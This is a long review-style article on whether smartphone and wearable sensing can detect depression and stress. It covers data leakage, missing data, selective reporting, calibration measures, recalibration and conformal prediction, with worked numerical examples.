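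A one-standard-deviation increase in location entropy was associated with about 0.71 times the odds of a high depression score among people with family incomes of $60,000 to $99,999, but about 1.42 times the odds among those with incomes below $20,000. More regular daily movement was associated with lower risk in employed people but higher risk in people on disability benefits. More time spent travelling was associated with lower risk in insured people but higher risk in uninsured people.

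A model trained on everyone learns the majority's pattern, in which movement is associated with better mental health. It therefore tends to rate a poor person as low risk even if she spent the week travelling by bus between benefit offices. The model's AUC was 0.46 within the lowest income group and 0.45 among the uninsured. Both values are slightly worse than guessing, although both confidence intervals reach 0.50.

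Adler and colleagues suggest that poorer people may travel for more stressful reasons, such as dealing with bureaucracy to receive government payments. The study also ran during the pandemic, when movement could mean going out to a risky job. The data don't directly support either explanation. The groups in which the association reversed were small, with 98 people in the lowest income group and 43 uninsured. The researchers also examined many features in many groups, so the reversals need to be confirmed in another dataset.

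The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) funded the study. NIMH's *Smartphone Data May Not Reliably Predict Depression Risk in Diverse Groups* explains the reversals clearly to the public, but calls the best model "only moderately accurate", which overstates the accuracy of a model with an AUC of 0.55 (chance is 0.5).

### One dataset, many papers

A meta-analysis from March 2026 had far more favourable results. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) pooled studies of watches and similar devices and reported an AUC of 0.96, with a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.93.

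Liu and colleagues report that 11 of the 16 studies in their review used one public dataset, Depresjon, which contains activity recordings from 55 people, 23 of them with depression. Their table supports a count of ten, because it lists the eleventh as a study of American adolescents whose data are not public. With either count, most of the evidence comes from the same few dozen people. Liu and colleagues excluded seven other studies for overlapping participants but kept these, so their total of 1,189 patients counts the same people many times. The confidence interval around the AUC, 0.94 to 0.98, is therefore much too narrow.

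Repeated work on one small dataset also favours methods that happen to suit those 55 people, because each new team can see what worked before and adjust its method. All the pooled results come from internal validation, so none measures how a finished model performs on people from outside the study.

The studies also take different numbers of samples from the 55 people. Some use one sample per person, while others cut the recordings into pieces and have 2,483, 3,574 or 4,125 samples. One team with 3,574 samples reported a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99 each, while another with 55 samples reported a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.78. If 20% of a group has depression, the pooled figures imply that 76% of the people flagged have it, but the figures from the study with 55 samples imply 42%.

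### Recognising the person instead of the depression

Cutting up recordings is harmless if all the pieces from one person stay together, either in the training data or in the test data. If one person's pieces are in both, the model can score well without learning anything about depression.

Suppose a woman with depression wears a watch for 14 days, all labelled "depressed", and researchers train a model on 11 of those days and test it on the other three. The model can learn to label a day "depressed" when the wearer gets up at 5:40, walks little before noon and has a resting heart rate of 58. It then classifies the three test days correctly because they match her usual pattern, but that pattern doesn't help it detect depression in a new woman who gets up at eight.

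To measure how recognisable people are, Xu and colleagues trained a simple model to tell which of 705 student records a day of sensor data came from, counting a student who returned in another year as a separate record. With 50 days of training data from each student, the model was right 46% of the time, compared with about 0.14% for guessing. A depression detector that only recognised people at that rate, and guessed for the rest, would classify about 73% of days correctly if half the people in the dataset were depressed and nobody's label changed. Recognition should be easier still among 55 people.

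Letting the same person's data into both the training and test sets can greatly raise measured accuracy. *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring* (Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas, 2026), a study of laboratory stress, kept the model and features fixed and changed only how the data were divided. F1 scores were 27 to 61 percentage points higher when the same person, or overlapping stretches of the same recording, could appear in both sets. The heart data came in five-minute windows, each starting one heartbeat after the last, so neighbouring windows were almost identical. On a third dataset, some models scored 90 to 98 with overlapping windows, while performance on new people was at chance.

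They also cite a test by the creators of SWELL-KW, a dataset of office workers under stress. Accuracy was 90.0% with a random split but 58.9% on a person whose data was not used in training. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 61.8% of the time.

The equivalent of Depresjon in stress research is WESAD, a dataset of 15 participants, 12 of them men. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress measurement in college students, counts 67 studies that used it.

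Most of the low results for depression come from studies that avoided putting the same person's data in both the training and test sets. Adler and colleagues kept each person's data together in their study of 650 people, and Müller and colleagues and Hehlmann and colleagues classified people rather than days. In the GLOBEM tests within a single year, the same students were in both sets, so the 0.691 may partly reflect recognition of individual students. Some returning students could also have been in both sets when the researchers tested on a fourth year, but those results were close to chance.

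Currey and Torous do not say that they kept each student's weeks together when splitting the data. Any leakage would have raised their accuracy, so it cannot explain why passive data did poorly, but it may have contributed to the good results with daily surveys. The sample counts in the Depresjon studies also suggest possible leakage, but a study can cut up its recordings and still split them properly, so only checking the original papers would settle the question.

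### Missing data

Even a proper split by person does not help if the people or days with usable data are unusual. In *Increasing the value of digital phenotyping through reducing missingness*, Currey and Torous (2023) examined seven of their own group's studies and found that only 49% of the 1,178 participants had GPS data for more than half the time the app should have been recording.

Passive data collection still depends on people using the app, because phones tend to shut down apps that nobody opens. Average coverage had fallen by 19% after three days without any activity in the app, and by about a third after a week.

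Gaps in the GPS data also distort the features. The researchers' software labels the place with the most GPS points as home. If a phone records constantly at the gym but only occasionally at home, the software labels the gym as home and greatly underestimates time at home. In one of the student studies, about 15% of days had GPS coverage below 50%, and excluding those days changed the correlations between features.

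Cleaning the data can also introduce bias. Researchers commonly discard any day on which a participant wore the device for less than ten hours. Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Population differences in wearable device wear time*, applied this rule to Fitbit data from a large American health research programme. The rule removed 74.4% of days from people with major depressive disorder but 20.9% from controls.

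That difference probably exaggerates how often people with depression take the device off. Hurwitz and colleagues counted an hour as worn only if the Fitbit recorded steps, so an hour spent sitting still counted as unworn. But this makes the rule even less suitable for depression research, because it discards the least active days. A study that applies it may compare people with depression on their better days with everyone else on ordinary days.

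Not every study finds that missing data is related to symptoms. Currey and Torous cite an analysis of 623 people in which the amount of data collected was unrelated to depression at the start of the study, although only 110 of them had more than half the expected data from every sensor. In Currey and Torous's own studies, the amount did vary with anxiety and depression scores, and was lower among men and African American participants.

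The gaps themselves may be informative. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* describes a study of people with schizophrenia in which sensor coverage and the timing of survey answers were associated with later symptoms, though the analysis did not correct for multiple tests. A model could use these associations, but it might then be detecting who opens the app, and a change in the phone's battery settings could make it fail.

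### Selective reporting

Choosing the best of many set-ups can inflate a published figure even when each test was done properly. This problem has already appeared with the DAIC-WOZ interviews.

Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, used data from StudentLife and from CrossCheck, a study of 61 people with schizophrenia or related disorders. For each study, they trained models to predict answers about stress and sleep quality, leaving out one participant at a time for testing. They tried 432 combinations of settings for each outcome, compared each with a baseline that always predicted the average answer, and reported every attempt.

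When the models were trained on data from only one study, between 9 and 28 of the 432 combinations significantly beat the baseline. About 22 would do so by chance at the usual significance threshold. None remained significant after even a lenient correction for the number of tests. A team that reported only one of those successes would appear to have a working model.

A correction can also change the conclusion of a simple correlation study. *Mobility-Based Smartphone Digital Phenotypes for Unobtrusively Capturing Everyday Cognition*, a study of older adults, reports that a combined measure of movement correlated with depression at 0.39 (p = 0.02), but that this link did not survive correction for multiple comparisons. A summary that quoted only the 0.39 would leave out the second result.

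Reviews can unintentionally leave out unfavourable results. *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression* covers only undergraduates, so it includes the AUC of 0.82 that Müller and colleagues found for 57 students but not the 0.57 they found for their 5,262 other participants. It also attributes the 0.82 to a random forest, although Müller and colleagues used logistic regression. The review does rate the quality of evidence as very low in every study it includes.

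Inconsistent reporting makes such omissions harder to notice. The technologies covered in *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, a 2025 systematic review, were difficult to compare because the field has no standard way to evaluate them or report the results.

### What better methods have gained

Researchers who remain hopeful can fairly call many of these tests too crude. A single model for everybody ignores differences between people, studies compute features in incompatible ways, and most samples are small. Researchers have proposed and tried remedies for each of these problems.

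Personal models learn from a user's own earlier data. In the study of 650 people, Adler and colleagues found that personalising raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.68, a larger gain than most others in this literature. But assuming that each person's first PHQ-8 result would never change gave an AUC above 0.80. People's depression scores are fairly stable over a few months, so a model that learns someone's usual level will look accurate even if it cannot detect change.

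A personal model normally needs at least one questionnaire answer from the user, so a fair test compares it with a forecast based on that answer alone. If the model is for an app meant to detect when someone gets worse, it should also be tested on the people whose scores changed. Personal models are still worth pursuing, given their better forecasts in the 65-person study described earlier.

Personalising can also mean training a model on data from other people who behave like the user. In their study pooling StudentLife and CrossCheck, Adler and colleagues found that this helped in only one of four cases, which was predicting stress in CrossCheck.

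Harmonised features would let researchers combine studies. To pool their two datasets, Adler and colleagues had to compute the same 44 features in each, and only three symptom questions were similar enough to compare. Models trained on the combined data beat the baseline more often than models trained on one study. For stress in CrossCheck, they did so in 86 of the 432 combinations, compared with 28 for models trained on one study, and 60 of the 86 remained statistically significant after correction. However, the smallest error was about the same with one study as with two. The training data always included other people from the participant's own study, so these results do not show that a model would work in a third study.

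Larger samples have mostly produced lower and more precise estimates. Müller and colleagues' study of 5,262 people shows quite clearly that the AUC for GPS alone is near 0.57 in such a population. Larger samples also let researchers find associations that reverse between groups, which a study of 50 students would miss.

Adler and colleagues see the reversals in their 2024 study as a reason to build models for specific populations. But Müller and colleagues had already tried this with demographic groups and found an average AUC of 0.52. The relevant groups may not be defined by age, sex or income. People's reasons for travelling might be more relevant, but phones do not record them.

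The largest improvement in Currey and Torous's student study came from asking people short questions every day. Since few people will answer surveys indefinitely, they suggest using passive data to decide when to ask. A false alarm would then take a minute of the user's time, and the app would not have to report anything about the user's mood.

### How often the links held

The table counts the tests discussed so far. It does not estimate a success rate for the whole field, because the studies are not a random sample and some of them share data. For a model, "direction held" means it still did better than chance. The direction held in five of the 12 comparisons, though only barely in one, and the size held in two.

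| Link or model | Result in one group | Result in another group | Direction held? | Size held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement: more scattered locations, less depression | −0.58 in 18 adults | −0.17 in the pooled data of Terhorst and colleagues | Yes, on average | No |
| Movement: more time at home, more depression | 0.43 in 38 students | 0.10 in the same pooled data | Yes, on average | No |
| Movement: fewer or less varied places, then more depression | −0.17 in 282 adults | No significant link in students, in a shorter study by Currey and Torous | No | No |
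| Movement: higher location entropy, less depression | Present at incomes of $60,000 to $99,999 | Opposite link below $20,000, in the 2024 study by Adler and colleagues | No, reversed | No |
| Movement: GPS model, retrained | AUC 0.82 in 57 students | AUC 0.57 in 5,262 people, from Müller and colleagues | Barely | No |
| Sleep: shorter sleep, more depression, between people | Weak link in 170,320 WHOOP customers | Weak link in four yearly student groups, from Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, weak in both |
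| Sleep: the same link within one person | Shorter sleepers more depressed among WHOOP customers | Longer sleep than usual, more depression in 3,196 of them | No, reversed | No |
| Movement, sleep and phone use: finished model | Balanced accuracy 0.69 within one year | 0.50 in a different year, from Xu and colleagues | No | No |
| Voice: higher third spectral coefficient in depression | Present in Aachen | Present in Oldenburg | Yes | Yes, no significant difference |
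| Voice: higher shimmer in depression | Present in Aachen | Opposite difference in Oldenburg | No, reversed | No |
| Voice: model trained in Aachen | AUC 0.93 in Aachen, for an earlier version | AUC 0.63 in Oldenburg | Uncertain | No |
| Voice: Kintsugi's finished open model, against the PHQ-8 | AUC 0.71 in recorded interviews | AUC 0.51 in pregnant women | No | No |

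## How to check whether stated probabilities are right

A model can keep its AUC in a new group and still give people the wrong probabilities. Developers have to check separately whether, among people to whom an app gives a "30% chance of depression", 30 in every 100 score above the questionnaire cut-off. This check is simple but needs more people than most sensing studies recruit.

### Collecting and grouping the probabilities

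The developer first has to define the event exactly, for example "scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9 at the end of these two weeks". The finished model then produces a probability for each person, and the software stores it before anyone knows the outcome. Everyone has to fill in the questionnaire, including people with low probabilities. If only flagged users answer, nobody learns how many of the people given 5% scored 10 or more.

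The developer then groups people with similar probabilities and counts how many in each group had the outcome. The table shows invented results for 1,000 people, 100 of whom scored 10 or more.

| Stated probability | People | Scored 10 or more | Observed frequency | Error in the stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 42 | 7% | 2 points too low |
| 20% | 200 | 20 | 10% | 10 points too high |
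| 40% | 150 | 24 | 16% | 24 points too high |
| 70% | 50 | 14 | 28% | 42 points too high |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the points rise from left to right, so higher probabilities go with more frequent symptoms. But the first point lies slightly above the diagonal, and the other three fall further and further below it.

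### Measuring the error

Calibration-in-the-large compares the average stated probability with the observed frequency. In the table these are 16.5% and 10%, so the model overstates the risk by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Researchers often express this as a calibration intercept, using odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event). *Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model* describes the usual calculation, a logistic regression that finds the one number to add to the logarithm of everyone's odds so that the average probability matches the observed frequency. This number is 0 for a perfect model and about −0.72 for the invented model, where adding it roughly halves everyone's odds.

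The calibration slope measures whether the probabilities are spread out by the right amount. It comes from a logistic regression of the outcome on the logarithm of the stated odds, and a perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1. The probabilities are too spread out if the slope is below 1 and too close together if it is above 1. A slope below 1 is the usual sign of a model that has learned chance patterns in its training data. The invented model has a slope of about 0.4.

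Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap between stated and observed values, weighted by the number of people in each group. In the table it is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.24 + 0.05 × 0.42 = 0.089. Because of the weighting, a large error that affects few people barely changes the ECE. The gap is 0.42 for the 50 people given 70%, yet they add only 0.021 to the total. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) therefore also measures calibration separately for each outcome class. ECE also depends on how the researcher divides people into groups.

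The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. When everyone in a group has the same stated probability, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency, so lower is better. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared differences between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate, so it grows as the model separates people better. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which no model can change. For the table, the score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.0197 − 0.0027 + 0.0900 = 0.1070.

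### Why calibration alone is not enough

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have depression, and an app gives everyone a probability of 10%. Its reliability diagram would have one point, on the diagonal, and its ECE would be zero. But the app would be useless for identifying who is more likely to have depression, so its AUC would be 0.5 and its resolution zero.

This useless app has a Brier score of 0.090, which is lower and therefore better than the invented model's 0.107. The model contains some information, with an AUC of about 0.63, similar to the better results from phone location data. But its exaggerated percentages worsen the score more than that information improves it. If the model instead gave each group its observed frequency, its score would be 0.0873, only 3% better than always stating the base rate, and the highest probability anyone received would be 28%.

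A Brier score means little without the base-rate score for the same group, which is the score from stating the group's base rate for every person. If 10% of people are cases, stating 10% every time scores 0.09, so a score of 0.14 would be poor. The same 0.14 would be good in a group where 41% are cases, because stating 41% every time scores 0.24.

### A finished model at a second university

One of the most complete recent checks of this kind used questionnaire answers rather than sensor data. Mao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification*, trained models on about 1,100 students at one Chinese university, using inputs that included self-reported sleep, screen time, body image and social support. They then applied the models unchanged to 1,468 students in Shanghai.

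The models ranked the new students well, with an AUC of 0.81 for both a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more and a GAD-7 score of 10 or more. For depression, the model's probabilities were only slightly better than stating the Shanghai base rate of 10.1% for everyone, with Brier scores of 0.090 and 0.091 (lower is better). For anxiety, they were worse than stating the base rate, with Brier scores of 0.063 and 0.051.

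The calibration intercept for anxiety was −1.227 and the slope was 1.102. On those figures, a student given a 30% chance of anxiety had a chance of about 10%. The published sensitivity and specificity also suggest that the model's probabilities were too high. They imply that the model gave about 61 students a probability above 50%, and that only about 19 of them (31%) scored above the cut-off.

Mao and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of students may explain part of the error. Those differences can't explain all of it, because the probabilities were already too high in cross-validation at the first university, with intercepts of −0.891 for depression and −0.961 for anxiety. A larger model with 70 inputs did better in Shanghai, with Brier scores of 0.080 for depression and 0.053 for anxiety, though the anxiety score is still slightly worse than that from predicting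 the base rate for everyone.

The ranking could still be useful. At a threshold chosen in the original sample, the depression model flagged about 36% of the Shanghai students, including 79% of those with high scores. A university could offer the flagged students a check-in, but it should not tell each of them the percentage the model produced. Mao and colleagues make much the same distinction between ranking people and stating individual risks.

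### Figures from sensing, speech and text

*Using Digital Phenotyping for Depression Screening in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration for a model that uses smartwatch data. The study followed 147 older adults in Wonju, South Korea, who filled in the PHQ-9 on a phone app every month. The model was trained on the earlier part of each person's record and tested on the later part. Its Brier score was 0.14, clearly better than the 0.24 it would have scored by predicting the base rate of about 41% for every test record.

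That is a good result, but it is weak evidence about sensors or new users. A record counted as positive at any PHQ-9 score above zero, whereas the usual cut-off is 10. The inputs included questionnaires on anxiety and loneliness as well as daily mood ratings. The model also estimated a starting level for each participant, so its predictions already reflected who usually had symptoms. For symptom severity, the calibration slope was 1.35, with an interval from 1.06 to 1.64, so the predicted scores were too close together. If that slope applies on the questionnaire's own scale, a predicted score of 8 would correspond to about 11 on average, which is above the cut-off.

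Studies of speech and text report ECE more often. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) gives a calibration error of 0.04. *R-GCRED*, a text-based system with a calibration step, reports 0.038, compared with 0.074 to 0.121 for five other models. *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026) tested an emotion-recognition model on speakers who were not in its training data and found an ECE of about 0.20, with confidence consistently too high. The confidence that language models state in words is about as poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). The low values are encouraging, but an ECE of 0.04 is meaningful only alongside a measure of discrimination, because a model that gave everyone the base rate would have an ECE of zero.

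### What a flag means at another base rate

Many apps give a yes or no instead of a percentage, but the user is likely to read a yes as "I probably have it". Whether that reading is right depends on the base rate as much as on the model.

Liu and colleagues report a pooled sensitivity of 0.89 and specificity of 0.93 for wearables. These figures are probably too high, as explained above, but suppose they were correct. Among 10,000 people with a base rate of 5%, 500 have depression and the device flags 445 of them. It also flags 7% of the other 9,500, which is 665 people. So the device flags 1,110 people in total, and 40% of them have depression.

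More typical models do much worse. Kintsugi's open voice model had an AUC of 0.706 on recorded interviews. If the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.65 each at the threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores. If 10% of people have the condition, a flag then raises a person's probability of having it to 17%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 6%.

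The table extends this calculation to other base rates. Its last row uses Liu and colleagues' pooled sensitivity (0.86) and specificity (0.65) for predicting depressive episodes. These estimates come from only three datasets.

| Model | Base rate 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.89, specificity 0.93 | 21% | 40% | 59% | 76% | 93% |
| Sensitivity 0.65, specificity 0.65 | 4% | 9% | 17% | 32% | 65% |
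| Sensitivity 0.86, specificity 0.65 | 5% | 11% | 21% | 38% | 71% |

Research samples often resemble the right-hand side of the table because researchers deliberately recruit people with symptoms. The users of an app sold to the public are closer to the left-hand side.

Stated probabilities change with the base rate too. In Wiley and colleagues' sample, 55.8% of the pregnant women scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in this sample and gives one woman a 70% probability of scoring that high. Her odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, and the odds for the whole group are 0.558/0.442 = 1.26. Her recording therefore multiplies her odds by 2.33/1.26 = 1.85, which is called the likelihood ratio.

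Wiley and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that about 21% of pregnant women have depression. In a clinic with that base rate, the starting odds are 0.21/0.79 = 0.27. Multiplying by 1.85 gives odds of 0.49, or a probability of 33%. An app that still reported 70% would be giving the woman a figure more than twice her true risk.

### Recalibration

The calculation just shown is the simplest form of recalibration. It needs only the new base rate, not outcomes for individual users. It assumes that cases have the same distribution of scores in both places, and that non-cases do too, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1.85. This assumption can fail badly. When checked against the PHQ-8, Kintsugi's model was close to chance in pregnant women, which means a likelihood ratio near 1. The right probability for every woman would then be about 21%, not 33%.

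A developer who has outcomes from the new population can estimate the correction instead of assuming it. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the model's scores, which corrects both the average and the spread of the probabilities. Applied to the invented model, it turns 5%, 20%, 40% and 70% into about 7%, 12%, 16% and 25%. Isotonic regression is more flexible, allowing any correction that never reverses the order of two scores, but it needs more data because it can fit noise in a small sample. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, which reduces overconfidence but cannot by itself correct a wrong base rate.

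None of these methods improves the ranking. After proper recalibration, a model that can't tell depressed people from others will give everyone a probability close to the base rate. This is useful because it reveals a weakness that the model's extreme percentages had hidden.

The correction is specific to the population whose outcomes were used to fit it. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2026) warns that calibration often gets worse in a new setting even when accuracy holds, and recommends checking it again after any adaptation. Mao and colleagues recommend assessing recalibration on a separate local sample. Testing it on the people whose data were used to fit it would make it look better than it is.

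### How many people a check needs

Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to everyone in a group, and that probability is correct. If the group has 25 people, chance alone will often put the observed frequency within 16 points of 20%, rather than exactly on it. With 100 people the margin is 8 points, and with 400 it is 4. A reliability diagram shows several such groups, and the high-risk ones are usually the smallest.

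Small groups also distort ECE. With ten people in each group and a true probability of 20%, the observed frequency differs from the true probability by nearly 10 percentage points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.10. With only 60 people, researchers can hardly tell a well-calibrated model from a fairly badly calibrated one.

A common recommendation is to validate a model on more than 100 people who have the outcome, which means over 1,000 participants if the base rate is 10%. The Shanghai sample had 148 students above the depression cut-off but only 79 above the anxiety cut-off, so its anxiety results are less certain.

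Sensing studies often seem to have far more data because they measure each person many times. Suppose 100 people each receive a daily probability and answer a daily question for 28 days. That makes 2,800 pairs, but a person who feels low on Monday is likely to feel low on Thursday. If any two days from the same person correlate at 0.6, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information about the overall frequency is

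2,800 / (1 + (28 − 1) × 0.6) = 2,800 / 17.2 ≈ 163

Treating all 2,800 pairs as independent gives a margin of error of 1.5 points for an observed frequency of 20%, but the correct margin is about 6 points. If the pairs were split into five groups for a reliability diagram, the margin for each group would be roughly 14 points.

Running the study for longer would barely help, because 100 people could never supply more than 100/0.6, or 167, independent observations, however many days they were tracked. Recruiting another 100 people would double that number. Researchers can get realistic margins of error from existing data by resampling whole people instead of single days.

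### Ranges with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single estimate with a range that contains the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The basic version works with any model. The researcher runs the model on people who were not in the training data and records the size of each error. The researcher then finds the margin that covers about 90% of those errors and applies it to either side of each new estimate.

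*Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning* (2026), a study of burnout and depression in students, used the prediction errors for 89 people to set a margin around each predicted score. The method sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the 81st as the margin, because 81 is 90% of 90 (the number of people plus one). If that error were 7 points, a student with a predicted score of 12 would get a range from 5 to 19.

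The method assumes that new people are exchangeable with the 89, meaning that only chance decided who was in which group. It needs no assumption about the shape of the errors or the quality of the model. The 90% is an average over all possible sets of 89 people. For any particular set, the true rate will usually lie between about 83% and 95%.

Li and Zhou (2024), in *Conformal Depression Prediction*, applied conformal prediction to depression scores estimated from videos of faces. They stress that the coverage guarantee holds on average over everyone, not for each person. Prediction intervals can reach 90% coverage by containing the true scores of nearly all the healthy participants while missing those of many severely depressed ones.

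A poor model still gets valid ranges, but they are wide. *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction* (Li and Zhou, 2025) applied the basic method to voice recordings from DAIC-WOZ, the interview collection described earlier. The ranges covered 93% of the true scores, but they were 20 points wide on average, and the PHQ-8 only runs from 0 to 24. A user told "your score is between 2 and 22" learns almost nothing about her score. But the range accurately shows how uncertain the prediction is, and an app that showed only the midpoint of 12 would hide that uncertainty.

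### When the population shifts

The guarantee can fail when the mix of people changes. Suppose ranges cover 95% of students and 45% of psychiatric outpatients. In a calibration group with nine students for every outpatient, the overall rate is the guaranteed 90%. In a clinic with nine outpatients for every student, it is 50%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this problem in general terms, and also reports that a shift towards easier cases makes coverage too high.

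*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how far coverage can fall in a COVID-19 case study. For a target of 90%, coverage was between 83.6% and 99.9% on validation data, but between 12% and 100% on later test data. Standard tests for a change in the data detected a change in every task, but could not distinguish the tasks where coverage collapsed from those where it held.

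This complicates the suggestion, based on the work of Wiley and colleagues, that an app could withhold its inference when a recording looks unlike the ones used in testing. Such a check would catch many unfamiliar recordings, but most differences may be harmless. The app might rarely answer if it withheld its inference for every difference, but if it ignored small ones it might miss one that matters. Outcomes from the new population are needed to tell which differences matter.

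Researchers have tried several fixes. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (2026) found that standard methods covered too few cases when brain recordings came from new patients. Giving more weight to similar examples in the calibration data improved coverage by up to 20%. In the COVID-19 study, a method that continually adjusts its ranges restored overall coverage but made the ranges much less informative. This method also needs a steady supply of true outcomes, so a depression app would have to keep asking users to fill in questionnaires.

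### Withholding an answer

An app can also withhold a prediction when its uncertainty is high, which researchers call abstention or selective prediction. They report the share of cases that get a prediction and the accuracy on those cases. Abstention helps only if uncertainty is higher for predictions with larger errors.

A model's stated uncertainty is sometimes higher when its errors are larger. *EviDep* (2026) estimates depression scores from recordings and attaches an uncertainty to each. The average error was 2.12 points in the most certain quarter of its predictions and 7.07 in the least certain quarter. The gain was smaller in the emotion study with an ECE of 0.20, where dropping the fifth of predictions that were most spread out raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.3%. Based on those figures, about 55% of the dropped predictions were correct.

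A model that is confidently wrong about someone is harder to deal with. In *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough*, Farahani, Cao and Rahmani (2026) trained a stress classifier on WESAD, a laboratory dataset of 15 people, and tested it on one person at a time. Its accuracy averaged 93%, but it missed all 21 one-minute windows of stress for one participant, Subject 14. Those were nearly a third of all the stress windows it missed in the dataset.

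The researchers built a monitor to catch such cases. It learns how closely a wearer's heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature move together when the wearer isn't stressed, and withholds the classifier's output when the pattern looks unusual for that person. For Subject 14, it withheld the output for three of the 21 windows, but the classifier still labelled the other 18 as unstressed.

Across the dataset, the monitor cut false alarms from 29 to 27. Withholding the same number of windows based on the classifier's confidence cut them to 25. In a second dataset of 35 people, the monitor cut false alarms from 94 to 92, while withholding windows based on confidence cut them to 71 and withholding them at random cut them to 87. Farahani and colleagues present the monitor as a possible part of a safer system, not as a safeguard on its own. Their negative result shows that a plausible rule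 for abstaining can do worse than chance, so any such rule needs to be compared with random abstention.

When an app can abstain, its accuracy figures can also hide which users get no answer. If depressed users have more gaps in their data, an app that abstains when data are sparse will abstain most often for them, and its accuracy on the remaining users would look excellent.

### Groups and individuals

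A model can be calibrated overall but wrong for every group. Suppose an app gives 100 women and 100 men each a 30% probability of scoring above the cut-off, and 40 of the women and 20 of the men do. The observed frequency is 60 in 200, or 30%, so the reliability diagram shows no error. But the app understates the women's risk by 10 percentage points and overstates the men's by the same amount. Finding these errors requires a separate diagram for each group, and each diagram needs as many people as the original.

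Li and Zhou looked for such differences in their conformal ranges. In DAIC-WOZ, the basic method covered 91.3% of women's scores and 95.6% of men's. Their own method, which adjusts the ranges by group, covered 92.2% and 92.7%. But the test group had only 47 people, so a four-point gap between the sexes amounts to about one person. In MODMA, another dataset they used, the test group had about ten people, so each person accounts for about ten points of coverage. They report coverage there to a hundredth of a percent, so the figures must be based on something other than a count of people, such as repeated runs or pieces of recordings. Studies this small cannot establish that a model is fair. *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) had a better basis for the same kind of check because it used a national American survey that deliberately includes extra people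 from minority groups.

The same problem appears within one person over time. If ten users each see "30% this week" for 20 weeks, and three score above the cut-off every week while the other seven never do, the 30% is perfectly calibrated across all users pooled together. But it is wrong for each user every week, and it gives no information about whether this week is worse than the last.

To test statements about one person, researchers need many outcomes from that person and a comparison with a forecast based only on their usual symptom level. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* made that comparison in a one-year study with daily symptom ratings, predicting later days from earlier ones. Phone and watch data improved on the personal baseline for only some participants, and the quality of the predictions varied greatly between people.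 An app could in principle run this test on each user and show forecasts only to users for whom they work, but it would need months of ratings first.

### Calibration against a questionnaire

This check shows only whether the probabilities match the reference standard, which may itself be wrong. As the earlier PHQ-9 figures imply, even a correct probability of scoring 10 or more can be much higher than the probability of having major depression. More data and better recalibration against the PHQ-9 would not change this.

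A model's probabilities can also be right for one questionnaire and wrong for another. In Wiley and colleagues' study of pregnant women, 55.8% scored above the cut-off on the PHQ-8 and 73.5% did so on the modified Edinburgh scale. A single set of probabilities can't average both 56% and 74%, so a model calibrated for one questionnaire must be wrong for the other. The message "70% likely to score 10 or more on the PHQ-8" is clumsier than "70% likely to be depressed", but someone can check it because it names the questionnaire.

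### How often published models report calibration

Most published models come without any of these checks. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* (Meehan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 308 models published up to September 2020, most of them built on clinical and demographic data. Studies reported discrimination, as an AUC or similar figure, for 88% of the models but tested calibration for only 22%. Of the 68 models tested for calibration, 36 had a calibration plot and another 15 had only a Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which gives a p-value but not the size or direction of the error.

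About 20% of the 308 models had been tested on an independent sample. Of the 49 with comparable figures, 38 had worse discrimination in the new sample. Only four of the other 11 were tested on a sample that included more than 100 people with the outcome.

Other reviews give external validation rates from 5% to 30%, but they count different things. *Implementing Precision Psychiatry* found 27 studies with externally validated models, which is 4.6% of the 584 modelling studies its search identified but 30% of the 89 that met its criteria. Nearly all of those criteria required some form of validation. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* cites another review with a rate of 20%.

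Passive sensing studies assess calibration much less often than even psychiatric prediction studies in general. Of the 42 studies that Shen and colleagues reviewed, one did so, which is the 2% mentioned earlier. Morgado also cites a review of psychiatric models based on brain imaging in which no study had assessed calibration.

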